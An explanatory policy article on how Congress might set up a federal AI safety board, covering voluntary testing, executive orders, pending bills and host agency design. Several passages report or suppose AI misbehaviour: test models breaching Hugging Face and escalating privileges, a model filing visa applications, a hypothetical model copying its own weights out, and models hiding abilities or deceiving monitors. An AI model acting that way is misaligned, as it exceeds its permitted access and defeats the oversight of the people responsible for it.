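# Setting up an independent federal AI safety board inside an existing US agency

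## What a federal AI safety board would be, and what exists now

A federal AI safety board would be a public body created by Congress to oversee the companies training the most capable general-purpose AI models. People in the field call these models frontier models and the companies that train them, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, developers. The United States had no such board in early December 2026, but several bills from that year would create one inside an existing department or commission, called its host agency. What the board could do would depend on the powers Congress gave it in the statute.

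### How Congress makes a regulator

To create an agency, both chambers of Congress pass a bill and the President signs it. The resulting statute sets the agency's purpose, who runs it, how those people are chosen, and what they may do to private companies. Money usually comes separately, through yearly appropriations. The agency has only the powers its statutes give it. If Congress never gave it authority to demand a company's records, it can ask for them, but the company can refuse.

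A president can also act without Congress by signing an executive order, which tells executive branch officials how to use powers they already hold. An order can't by itself put a new legal duty on a private firm. A cabinet secretary can likewise open an office within a department. The next president or secretary can quickly undo either one. Most of what the federal government now does to vet frontier models rests on such orders and offices.

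An executive department, such as Commerce or Energy, is run by a secretary whom the President nominates, the Senate confirms, and the President may dismiss at any time for any reason. An independent commission is run by several members who vote on its decisions. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, has five seats with staggered seven-year terms, and no more than three commissioners may belong to one party. Its statute lets the President remove a commissioner only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. Lawyers call this restriction removal protection, and for about ninety years it was most of what "independent" meant. The Supreme Court's June 2026 decision in Trump v. Slaughter changed how far Congress can rely on it.

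A board inside a department or commission uses its host's payroll, lawyers and offices, and often has a line in its host's budget. Congress decides whether the host can also give the board instructions. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission has been inside the Department of Energy since 1977, but the Secretary of Energy has no authority to direct its members' decisions. For an AI safety board, Congress could instead require the host department's secretary to approve everything the board does, which would make it closer to an expert committee.

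Four terms of administrative law come up constantly in this debate.

- **Rule:** a binding requirement for everyone in some category, which an agency normally issues after publishing a draft and taking public comments. A federal rule requires a rear-view camera in every new car.
- **Order:** a binding decision about one named company, as when the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) orders a food maker to recall a contaminated batch. (An executive order, despite the name, is a different thing.)
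- **Licensing:** a system in which an activity is illegal until the regulator approves it. No company may sell a new prescription drug before the FDA has said yes.
- **Enforcement:** finding violations and attaching consequences to them. A federal workplace inspector who finds roofers working without fall protection can start a case that ends in a fine.

For a developer, licensing is the heaviest of these, because under a licensing system the regulator can stop a release by doing nothing.

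### Testing by agreement

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) runs the oldest of the current arrangements. It is a unit of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement and standards laboratory. CAISI tests models by agreement with the companies that own them. Its agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI date from August 2024, as MeriTalk reports, and Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed agreements on 5 May 2026. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing*, government evaluators may examine a model before and after its public release. Developers may also hand over versions with the safeguards reduced or removed, which lets testers see what a model can do without them.

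The terms of these agreements last as long as both sides accept them. CAISI has already renegotiated its earlier partnerships to fit directives from the Commerce Secretary and the administration's AI Action Plan, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. It cannot require a developer to submit a model, delay a release while tests run, or fine anyone. In *A view from DC*, Zweifel-Keegan calls it the government's "voluntary testing ground" and notes that a bipartisan House draft would formally authorise the office and give it $100 million a year.

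### The June 2026 executive order

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, on 2 June 2026 (Federal Register, 2026). It gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency 60 days to produce a classified method for measuring how good a model is at hacking, and a voluntary framework for developers whose models score high enough. The director of the NSA decides which models meet that threshold and count as "covered frontier models".

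A participating developer can ask whether a model still in development would count as a covered model. It can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before "trusted partners" receive it. The developer can also help choose these partners, who get the model before its public launch so that they can strengthen critical infrastructure.

As written, the order applies to models based only on their cyber capability, so it would not cover a model that was mediocre at hacking but excellent at helping someone design a pathogen. The Commerce Department, which houses CAISI, has only a consulting role.

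The order also explicitly states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits for new models. It directs the Attorney General to prioritise prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers, but under existing criminal statutes. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) agrees that developers have no formal obligations under the order, but asks whether officials might use the early-access window to impose "soft mandates".

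BBB National Programs' *Voluntary Review Is Not the Same Thing as AI Accountability* recounts that concern about the hacking ability of Anthropic's latest models led to government export-control measures soon after the order came out. Export controls have their own statutory basis and bind a company whether or not it agrees. The government therefore has some power to compel companies that develop frontier models, but that power lies outside the voluntary review.

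Officials finished the framework at the start of August and presented it at a meeting with a small group of companies, which agreed to it. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reported that the White House had no plans to show it to anyone else. Two days later, Fortune (2026) listed what the public and much of the industry still did not know, including which models the framework covers, where the thresholds lie and who the trusted partners are. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) points out that the President's order classifies the benchmarking but not the framework, so the secrecy was partly a choice. In *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), from the advocacy organisation Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a group of advocates asked the President on 9 September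 to publish the framework. Until he does, a smaller developer may struggle to tell whether its next model is close to the thresholds, and outsiders have no published terms for judging the reviews.

### The White House Accord and its task force

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, dated 29 September 2026, covers how companies govern themselves as well as hacking. "Super intelligence" is the President's preferred name for AI (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI (later listed as SpaceX) signed the accord. They promised internal controls, audits and oversight by their boards of directors.

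The Accord had no dates in it until 3 December, when the companies and the administration agreed on some. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, sets them out:

| What each company has said it will do | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Set up a team of its own to watch over the safety of its models | 31 December 2026 |
| Hire an outside auditor | 31 December 2026 |
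| Make public a plan, with dates, for technical safety controls | 31 December 2026 |
| Adopt minimum internal standards for the controls | 31 January 2027 |
| Aim to convene independent members of its board to check compliance | 31 January 2027 |

The company hires the auditor, the standards are its own, and the last item is only an aim. Auditors have no deadline. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarizes part of the terms as "police yourselves", which seems about right.

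Trump has called the Accord "morally binding" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*), but it has no legal force, so a company that misses the January date breaks no rule. One possible exception is a developer that advertised an audit it never bought, because the FTC can already pursue companies that deceive consumers. That power comes from the FTC's own statute and covers false claims, not unsafe models.

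The Super Intelligence Force, a task force that Trump announced on 4 October, runs the Accord. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, chairs it. The other leaders are Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the FTC; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, who directs the federal personnel office. The group reports to the President and the White House chief of staff, according to Xinhua's *Trump announces new federal task force to coordinate AI efforts* (2026). This reporting line makes it very different from an independent regulator.

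The task force adopted its charter on 15 October, which started a 120-day window, ending in mid-February 2027, for working out how the government should handle AI. At that meeting, the members commissioned a risk report from the President's science advisers covering cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and dual-use applications, and "model control and accountability" (Gold, 2026, *White House's AI task force gets to work*). They did not discuss new laws or rules. Michael is to build a system for developers to warn the government early about breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (tricks that get a model past its safeguards).

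The leaders warned AI companies that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated", in a statement that Stan quotes. But a presidential task force has no power of its own to issue a rule, demand documents or impose a fine. Its leverage comes from the other offices its members hold, and from the reluctance of most companies to be on bad terms with the White House.

### What went wrong in 2026

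Part of the pressure for something firmer came from several incidents in which models under test acted on real systems outside the test. On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its models were behind a breach at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. According to OpenAI's account, summarised in Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), the models were GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model, and OpenAI had deliberately reduced their safeguards for an internal hacking evaluation called ExploitGym. OpenAI said the models became "hyperfocused" on obtaining the test's solution and went to extreme lengths to get it. Hugging Face said that the agent gained higher privileges and moved through its internal infrastructure. OpenAI called this "an unprecedented cyber incident". In October, a State Department spokesman said that an Anthropic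 model under test had submitted visa applications. Gold's *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (2026) reported that this episode prompted the task force's first action, an instruction to companies to report rogue behaviour and fix it immediately. The public knows about the July breach only from OpenAI and Hugging Face, because no federal AI regulator existed that could demand the logs.

### Two opposing starting points

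Before any of this, in its March 2026 National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence, the White House had told Congress to "not create any new federal rulemaking body to regulate AI". It wanted existing agencies to oversee AI in their own sectors, with industry leading on standards. Zweifel-Keegan contrasts this approach with the House draft. The framework is a set of proposals to Congress and has no legal force. The case for relying on existing agencies is reasonable, because officials who already regulate cars or medicines know those fields and a new body would take time to learn them. The case is weaker for a general-purpose model that breaks into another company's servers during a test, because no sector regulator is obviously responsible for that.

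In mid-September, with the summer's incidents in the news, the President still said no new controls were needed. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) quotes him as claiming to already have "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power over these companies." Speaker Mike Johnson said the companies could regulate themselves.

On 16 September, 20 organisations and five individuals took the opposite view in a letter to the Senate's leaders, published by ARI (2026). The signatories range from Consumer Reports and Common Cause to the Institute for Family Studies and the Future of Life Institute. They want Congress to empower the government, not the companies, to set mandatory and enforceable safety standards for advanced AI. They also want compulsory independent audits, and they want federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed. They argue that voluntary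 commitments "reach only as far as tech companies will allow them to". The Accord, which came two weeks later, nominally provides for outside audits but does not make them compulsory, which was the point of the signatories' request.

These positions leave more room for compromise than the rhetoric suggests. The White House objected to a new body that makes rules. The signatories asked for binding standards but did not specify which part of the government should write them. An existing department could write the standards and meet the letter's central demand without contradicting the White House's objection, read literally. Whether a board inside an existing agency could do the same depends a good deal on who issues the rules. If the board issues them itself, it is a new rulemaking body even inside that agency. It arguably is not one if it only drafts rules for a secretary to sign.

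Leading developers have proposed a self-regulatory organisation modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, the private body that writes and enforces rules for American stockbrokers under government supervision. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has reportedly discussed the idea with the developers, according to King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* (2026).

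In September no AI safety bill had nearly enough support to pass. The balance in Congress has since shifted. Democrats will take the majority in both chambers in January 2027, and three House members from both parties are launching a caucus on AI safety, as Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026) reports. The article also cites a Quinnipiac poll in which 91 percent of Americans said the country should establish safety guardrails for AI. A bill would still need the President's signature, or a two-thirds vote in each chamber to override a veto.

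## Writing the mandate: which models, which companies, which harms

A bill's definitions determine much of what a board can do. A board with the power to demand records from "frontier developers" can't use it on a company that falls outside the definition. A board that may act only on "catastrophic" risks must first show that a problem is catastrophic. The bills now in Congress borrow much of their wording from each other, but they set different limits on which companies and risks they cover.

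### Which models and companies

The simplest way to define which models the mandate covers is to set a threshold for the number of additions and multiplications used in training, which a developer can estimate before it starts. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill of 2025, which would set up a testing programme in the Department of Energy, covers any AI system whose training took more than 10^26 of these operations, according to LegisLetter's *S. 2938*. A cluster of 20,000 chips that each sustained 10^15 operations per second would reach this threshold in about 58 days.

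With a compute threshold, a company knows in advance whether the law applies, and nobody has to agree on what the model can do. But compute is only a proxy for danger, and it becomes a worse one each year because researchers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less training. If the compute needed for a dangerous skill halved every year, a skill that takes 3×10^26 operations today would fall below the threshold in less than two years.

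Senator Mark Warner's S.5061, the *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026*, defines its scope by capability rather than compute. It covers a model, or a system combining several models, that "exhibits or could be modified to exhibit high levels of performance" at tasks that seriously endanger national security, the economy or public health. An Artificial Intelligence Risk Board inside NIST would develop the tests for deciding which capabilities qualify. The words "could be modified" matter a lot because a model that refuses to write malware when it is released may well write it after a little retraining.

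Defining covered models by their capabilities gets closer to what people are worried about, but it depends on measurements that are still immature. Commenting on another federal proposal, the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) argued that even hacking and weapons-related capabilities lack agreed evaluation methods. It also objected to a plan for CAISI to develop the methods later, together with the companies it would be evaluating. A developer also may not find out that it has built a covered model until it has already paid for the training.

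The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) bases its requirements on the company as well as the model. The July version defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model above the same 10^26 threshold. Every company that trains one, or starts to, must meet some basic transparency requirements and report incidents. A "large" developer, with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years, must also publish a safety framework and hire an annual auditor. For a "very large" developer, the figures are $5 billion and $10 billion, and a licensed independent verification organisation (a government-approved private auditor) also assesses its precautions. Representative Scott Franklin, one of the sponsors, explained that "not every AI developer should be regulated the same way", as quoted in Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer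 bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

Size tiers spare small firms the cost of an audit, and revenue and spending are easier to check than a model's hacking ability. But a developer must exceed both the revenue and spending thresholds to move up a tier, so a research lab that had spent $20 billion and sold almost nothing would stay in the lightest one. The bill counts the revenue and spending of affiliates to stop companies from avoiding a tier by splitting up. However, its definition of an affiliate covers only control "through an intermediary", which, read literally, leaves out a subsidiary that the parent owns directly, apparently because of a drafting error.

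To see how the three approaches differ, imagine a company called Tarn with 60 employees, $10 million in revenue and $300 million in AI spending over three years. It trains a model with 4×10^25 operations, partly on the outputs of a much larger model. The model is as good as anything in the world at finding and exploiting unknown software flaws.

| Bill | What decides coverage | Tarn's model |
|---|---|---|
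| Hawley–Blumenthal | Training compute above 10^26 operations | Missed, at 40 percent of the line |
| FRONTIER Act (July) | The same compute line, then revenue and spending | Missed at the compute line; above it, Tarn would still be in the lightest tier |
| Warner's S.5061 | Performance at dangerous tasks | Covered, if the tests count hacking ability and someone has run them |

The "if" in the last row is a weakness because Warner's bill makes the provider register its own model, and Tarn has little reason to measure a skill when a high score brings legal duties. A model that hid its abilities during testing would cause the same problem.

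A regulator could also respond to efficiency gains by lowering the compute threshold, but the July FRONTIER Act allows it only to "increase" the thresholds, even though the same clause directs the official setting them to consider "advances in algorithmic and hardware efficiency". Better algorithms are a reason to lower the threshold, since they make small training runs more dangerous, while cheaper hardware is a reason to raise it, since 10^26 operations might one day be an ordinary run that many harmless companies can afford. Allowing only increases protects companies from a board that keeps expanding its jurisdiction, but it doesn't address the problem of Tarn.

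A sensible statute would probably combine two of these tests and require a model to meet only one. It would automatically cover models above a compute threshold and let the board add smaller models by name after testing them. Tarn would then be covered without every other 60-person company having to hire lawyers. This would give the board more discretion, and Congress would have to define that power very clearly for it to survive in court.

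### Which harms

In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026) as a discussion draft. It defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or of more than $1 billion in property damage. The size of the harm isn't enough. It also has to come from a model doing one of these things:

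- giving help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon that isn't publicly available;
- acting with "no meaningful human oversight" in a way that is a cyberattack, or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it;
- evading the control of its developer or user.

Anthropic used the same two figures in the bill it drafted for Congress in October (The Brussels Times, *Anthropic to put forward AI safety law*, 2026). Safety advocates complained that the bill would make it harder to stop a dangerous model, and Anthropic said it would revise the bill (Stanciuc, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, 2026).

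The FRONTIER Act, which grew out of the June draft, adds cyber weapons to the list but requires the harm to arise "from a single incident". If a model ran scams by itself and took $2,000 from each of a million people, it would steal $2 billion. The June wording covers this fairly easily, but under the Act's July wording the developer could argue that there were a million small incidents.

For the very large developers, the July bill also requires the private auditors to judge precautions adequate if the model's "anticipated benefits" outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of both. Weighing benefits against risk is reasonable in principle, but this standard is very permissive toward developers who expect a lot from AI. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), writes that AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten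 years. A developer that expects a benefit that large could justify a frightening amount of risk.

All of this concerns disasters, but a board would spend much more of its time on events where nothing terrible happened. We can test the definitions on one. Suppose an unreleased model running an overnight coding job finds a stray password, logs in to a rented server outside the company and starts copying its own weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) there. An engineer notices the traffic and cuts the connection after four minutes. No one gets hurt and the copy is useless.

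The term "catastrophic risk" fits this case poorly. The model did evade control, but the board would have to argue that a copy that never finished could foreseeably have caused 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. The House texts cover the case better with a separate term, "critical safety incident", which triggers a report. Both the June draft and the FRONTIER Act include loss of control of a model and unauthorised access to its weights, whether or not any harm follows. The June draft also counted any failure of a model's safeguards. The July bill dropped that and added cases where a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring, provided the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

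The other two bills define incidents more broadly. Warner's bill counts any event that "materially increases the risk" of danger to life, health, property or the environment, which clearly includes the stray-password incident, but reporting to its incident database would be voluntary. The Hawley–Blumenthal list of "adverse AI incidents", as LegisLetter summarises it, includes loss of control, scheming and mere attempts, along with serious erosion of labour markets, economic competition and civil liberties. The last three are real concerns, but they are too broad for a small testing office to take on.

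Existing state laws mostly would not cover a near miss. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compares the June draft with the laws of California, New York and Illinois, and finds that the states generally require actual harm before an event counts as a critical safety incident.

Even the better federal wording could be disputed. The July bill defines 22 terms but not "loss of control", so a developer could argue that four minutes doesn't qualify. As a precedent, the Institute for Security and Technology cites the law on reporting cyber incidents in critical infrastructure, which still had no settled definition of an incident that companies must report four years after Congress passed it. The breach at Hugging Face in July, which OpenAI's models carried out during a hacking test, gave lawmakers a chance to be more specific. A month later, Representative Suhas Subramanyam,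 a cosponsor of the FRONTIER Act, was pushing to add language on containing models (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*).

Some thresholds can be lower than others. A report takes a developer a few days of staff time, while an order to shut down a model could cost it billions, so it makes sense to require reports of near misses and save the 50-person or $1 billion test for the strongest orders. If that test applied to reports too, the board would find out about a dangerous pattern only after it had hurt someone.

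### Training and internal use

The model that found the password had no customers. Under Warner's bill, a provider must give the government access starting 21 days before it introduces a model "into interstate or foreign commerce", and the registry lists models available to the public. A developer could probably use a more powerful model internally for a year without giving the government access or registering it, unless a court decided that internal use counted as commerce.

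A mandate that covered only released models would leave a serious gap. One of the models behind the Hugging Face breach was unreleased. Thieves can steal a model's weights as soon as they exist, and a model can escape from a company's network before its release. Staff may also be using versions without the safeguards that the public gets.

The other bills reach further back, to different degrees:

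- **Hawley–Blumenthal:** developers come under the programme when they begin a training run above the compute line. The bill's outright ban applies only to deploying a system without complying, but deployment includes open-source release, as LegisLetter notes.
- **FRONTIER Act (July):** catastrophic risk can come from a model's "development, storage, use, or deployment". A large developer's published framework must explain how it decides whether to use a model internally.
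- **SAFE AI Act draft:** government evaluators would work inside the companies and test models before internal as well as external deployment, according to Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*.

One practical objection to the strictest version is that developers save many intermediate copies of a model during training, and their engineers try these out constantly. If every trial counted as a deployment, testing would never end, and engineers would have to schedule a government test before ordinary debugging. Drafters could avoid this by requiring a test only before particular uses, such as the first time a model runs unattended with access to the company's network or the first time it does substantial work on its successor.

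### Limits on the pace of development

The SAFE AI Act draft gives special attention to the use of AI models to help build better models, which then help build still better ones. People in the field call this recursive self-improvement. The fear is that this loop could run faster than anyone can check the results.

The draft would let CAISI make companies set and obey "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities", or on the inputs to development, and "maintain specified levels of meaningful human oversight". Hashim and colleagues, who quote these passages, conclude that CAISI could in effect ban fully automated AI research, and call the draft the first bill to tackle the problem directly. Unlike an ordinary safety standard, which applies to a particular model, this power would apply to the speed of a company's whole research programme, and no other power in these bills goes so far.

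Some of the support comes from inside the industry. In July, more than 1,000 employees of frontier developers signed an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for pacing automated AI development (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, *How to pace the US frontier*, 2026). In September, Amodei argued that companies must slow capability growth so that work on preventing risks can keep up. His follow-up essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), proposes principles for legislation.

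Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports two waiting periods from that second essay. Anthropic will wait 14 days before it uses a new frontier model to improve the next one, and Amodei proposes a legal minimum of 60 to 90 days. If every model had to wait before helping with its successor, a 14-day wait would allow at most 26 rounds a year, even if training took no time, and a 90-day wait would allow at most four. The gap between Anthropic's own wait and the proposed minimum shows why a company might want legislation, since a company that waits alone gives its competitors extra time.

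The usual objection is that if American companies slow down and Chinese ones don't, the United States could lose its lead and the world might be no safer. Lifland and colleagues answer that a domestic slowdown would slow China too, because Chinese companies would have weaker American models to learn from and less worth stealing. This is probably true to some extent, but it doesn't show that China would slow down as much as the United States.

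Supporters of pacing disagree about how far it should go. Amodei rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. Lifland (2026) argues in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that getting the risk very low would take many years of slowdown, much longer than the American lead. He wants AI research paused as soon as possible while the United States tries to negotiate an international deal. If he's right, a domestic board with power over pacing could gain some time but couldn't solve the problem.

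Measurement is also a bigger problem here than anywhere else in the mandate. To enforce a limit on capability growth, a board needs a way to measure capabilities, but the Institute for Security and Technology lists recursive self-improvement among the areas without an agreed evaluation method, so a company could dispute every score. Limits on inputs, such as the compute used for automated research, would be easier to enforce. A waiting period would be easiest because the board would mostly need to check dates. A requirement for "meaningful human oversight" would fall between these extremes. The board could check whether a person approved each major training run, but approval doesn't guarantee that the person understood what they approved.

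Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would not take effect for 18 months, which could undo much of the benefit. Hashim and colleagues call this delay the Act's biggest problem.

### Overlap with sector regulators

A hospital might buy diagnostic software built on a frontier model. The FDA already regulates such software when it counts as a medical device, and evaluates whether it is safe and effective for its stated purpose. An AI board would evaluate the underlying model for other risks, for example whether it could help someone make a pathogen.

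The House definitions of catastrophic risk separate these jobs fairly well. If the software misdiagnosed 60 patients and they died, the toll would pass the 50-person threshold, but the case would stay with the FDA because an accidental misdiagnosis isn't a weapon, a cyberattack, a crime like murder or theft, or an escape from control. The boundary is less clear in Warner's bill, which defines a covered model by reference to serious risks to "public health or safety" in general. The Hawley–Blumenthal list would extend the programme into areas that are the responsibility of the Labor Department and the competition authorities.

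Even with good definitions, the board's orders could conflict with other agencies' decisions. Suppose the board makes a developer retrain its model to refuse certain biology questions, and the retrained model is worse at reading pathology reports. The hospital's software would then perform differently from when the FDA made its decision about it. The June draft would have CAISI produce evaluation resources for other agencies, meet with them twice a year and speed up national standards in fields including health care. The meetings would be useful, but they wouldn't settle which agency prevails in such a case. A statute could require the board to warn the FDA before ordering a change that might affect medical products, except in emergencies. It could also state that the FDA keeps all its existing powers over the products themselves.

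In March, the White House preferred to leave AI to the sector regulators. A narrow mandate partly follows that position, because it gives the board only those risks from general-purpose models that no sector regulator is looking for.

### State law

California, New York and Illinois have enacted frontier AI laws covering transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting (AEI, *Regulating the Frontier*, 2026). Congress can preempt (displace) such laws or leave them in place and add federal duties.

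The June draft would have barred states for three years from adopting or enforcing any law that "specifically regulates" the development of an AI model. States could still have applied general laws, such as those on fraud, and regulated how companies offer and use AI after release. The Future of Privacy Forum expects that the draft would have affected the three frontier laws most, but warns that development and deployment are hard to separate. A state law on how companies offer chatbots to the public would probably stand, but a court might well strike down any part that forced a company to change how it trains its chatbot.

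Preemption was nearly a requirement for a bipartisan bill. Obernolte spent months looking for a Democrat who would accept it, according to LawAI, and Trahan wrote that the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model moved her to support the draft. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that she had already faced significant pushback over preemption. In July 2025, the Senate had voted 99–1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) reported opposition to the June draft from industry, civil society and labour groups.

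The proposals then diverged on how far to preempt state AI laws. The July FRONTIER Act narrowed preemption to transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. A September draft from Senate negotiators would still have overridden state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). By early December, three proposed bills would leave stronger state laws in place: the SAFE AI Act draft, Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act and Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act. Hashim and colleagues call this "a remarkable shift in what's politically acceptable".

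The argument for a single national standard is that a developer trains one model for the whole country and can't easily train a separate one for Illinois. The FRONTIER Act's sponsors wanted to avoid a patchwork of state rules and give developers "clear rules of the road", in Obernolte's words to Ripon Advance. State laws already differ on deadlines, with California giving a company 15 days to report a critical safety incident and New York and Illinois giving it 72 hours. If federal law sets only a minimum, developers may end up following the strictest large state's rules nationwide.

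On the other side, Representative Sara Jacobs describes the SAFE AI Act as "a floor – not a ceiling" in her office's *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). Her Republican cosponsor, Celeste Maloy, likes that it leaves room for Utah to set its own safeguards. State laws also provide a backup if a federal board starts late, runs out of money or answers to a president who doesn't want it to act.

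The patchwork argument seems strongest for paperwork, where a single incident form and deadline would save companies trouble with little loss of safety. The argument is much weaker as a reason to stop states from requiring stronger safeguards, especially before any federal ones exist. If a three-year freeze on state rules began when the President signed the bill, and the federal rules took effect 18 months later, developers would spend half of the freeze under neither state nor federal rules. Congress could avoid this by displacing each state duty only when the matching federal duty takes effect.

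## Choosing the host agency

Between September 2025 and December 2026, members of Congress put forward at least nine proposals to place oversight of frontier models in the federal government, seven of them in the Commerce Department.

| Proposal and sponsors | Date | Host | Who would run it | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, S.2938 (Hawley, Blumenthal) | 29 September 2025 | Energy | The Secretary of Energy, through an evaluation programme | In the Senate Commerce Committee |
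| Great American AI Act (Obernolte, Trahan) | 4 June 2026 | Commerce | A CAISI director chosen by the Secretary, who would make the rules | Discussion draft; one part became the FRONTIER Act |
| Secure AI Development Act, S.5061 (Warner) | 21 July 2026 | NIST, in Commerce | AI Risk Board of officials and outside experts | Introduced |
| FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925 (Obernolte, Trahan) | 23 July 2026 | Commerce | Under Secretary for AI Security, chosen by the Secretary | In two House committees |
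| AI Risk Management and Security Act (Warner) | September 2026 | Commerce | AI Safety Board | One senator blocked it on 29 September |
| Sanders–Casar bill | 23 September 2026 | None | A new Department of AI | Unveiled |
| SAFE AI Act (Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer) | Outline 19 November 2026, draft in early December | Commerce | CAISI and the Secretary | Discussion draft |
| MONITOR Act (Schiff) | 3 December 2026 | Commerce | A new regulator | Introduced |
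| Revised FRONTIER Act (Trahan) | By early December 2026 | Commerce | A new regulator | Obernolte not formally on it |

The last three entries follow a press account by Hashim and colleagues, which places a new regulator in Commerce in each case but doesn't describe who would choose its leaders. The Sanders–Casar entry also comes from a press report, PBS News' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). Confusingly, Warner has a separate bill called the SAFE AI Act, on AI-generated sexual abuse imagery, according to the Office of Sen. Warner (2026).

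All of these texts will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Commerce will probably remain the favoured host. The U.S. Senate's *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act* proposed an AI Safety Review Office there as early as December 2024. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee and so its likely next chair, wants experts at NIST to write enforceable safety standards, as set out in the committee's *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI* (October 2026).

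The only bill that names the Department of Energy as host has not advanced in over 14 months. Only one of the Senate Commerce Committee's 28 members has cosponsored it, according to Legisletter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*. Solender's *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (2026) reports that Hawley and Blumenthal were pressing congressional leaders in mid-September for a vote on their AI bill.

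### One department, several designs

Naming Commerce as the host leaves most of the design open, as the changes to the House texts show. The June draft would have made CAISI a statutory office with a director appointed by the Secretary (Office of Rep. Obernolte, *GAAIA Discussion Draft Section by Section*). The Secretary would also have issued the rules (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *Frequently Asked Questions*, 2026).

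The July bill dropped CAISI. It would give the rulemaking power to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who would also receive incident reports and license the private auditors. The sponsors call the rulemaking power "narrow" (Office of Rep. Trahan, *FRONTIER Act Section by Section*, 2026), but it covers the minimum contents of every large developer's safety framework.

*The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a post on the forum LessWrong, notes that the office appears only in one line of the bill's definitions. The Secretary alone could appoint the under secretary who would run it, while the Commerce Department's other under secretaries, including the head of NIST, need a presidential nomination and Senate confirmation. The post attributes this to a quirk of naming, because the job mostly inherits the duties that the June draft gave the CAISI director. That's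 plausible, but someone the post calls "one of the most important figures in the world for frontier AI regulation" could still take office without a public hearing.

### Warner's AI Risk Board

S.5061 describes its board in much more detail. The Commerce Secretary would have to set it up inside NIST within 90 days of the bill becoming law. Five officials would each choose at least one member:

- the director of NIST;
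- the Secretary of Commerce;
- the director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA);
- the director of the NSA;
- the Secretary of the Treasury.

The Commerce Secretary would also appoint members from outside the government. They would include technical experts with no ties to developers, technical experts who do have such ties, and people who know how to design tests for AI models. (Read literally, each outside member would need to be both tied and not tied to a developer, because the drafters joined the categories with "and". A later clause refers to members' "stakeholder category", so they evidently meant separate seats.)

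It makes sense to include people from developers because many of those who best understand frontier models work there. But the U.S. Senate text does not set the board's size or limit the industry's share of members. Suppose each of the five officials chose one member, and the Secretary then added two independent experts and eight people from developers. Those eight would be a majority of a 15-member board that decides by majority vote. The other officials could respond by adding members of their own, but that would be a poor way to settle a technical question. Federal law on advisory committees calls for balanced membership, but that standard is vague.

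Members would have to disclose their financial and employment ties and stay out of votes from which they or their employer would "directly and materially benefit". This rule works well for a vote about one company but less well for the board's main task, deciding which capabilities count as dangerous, because that decision affects every developer at once. An engineer whose employer would escape registration under a looser test could argue that the benefit wasn't direct.

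Each member would serve up to three years and could serve a second term of the same length. The board would elect its own chair for a single term of up to two years. If a member left early, the chair would nominate a replacement for the others to approve.

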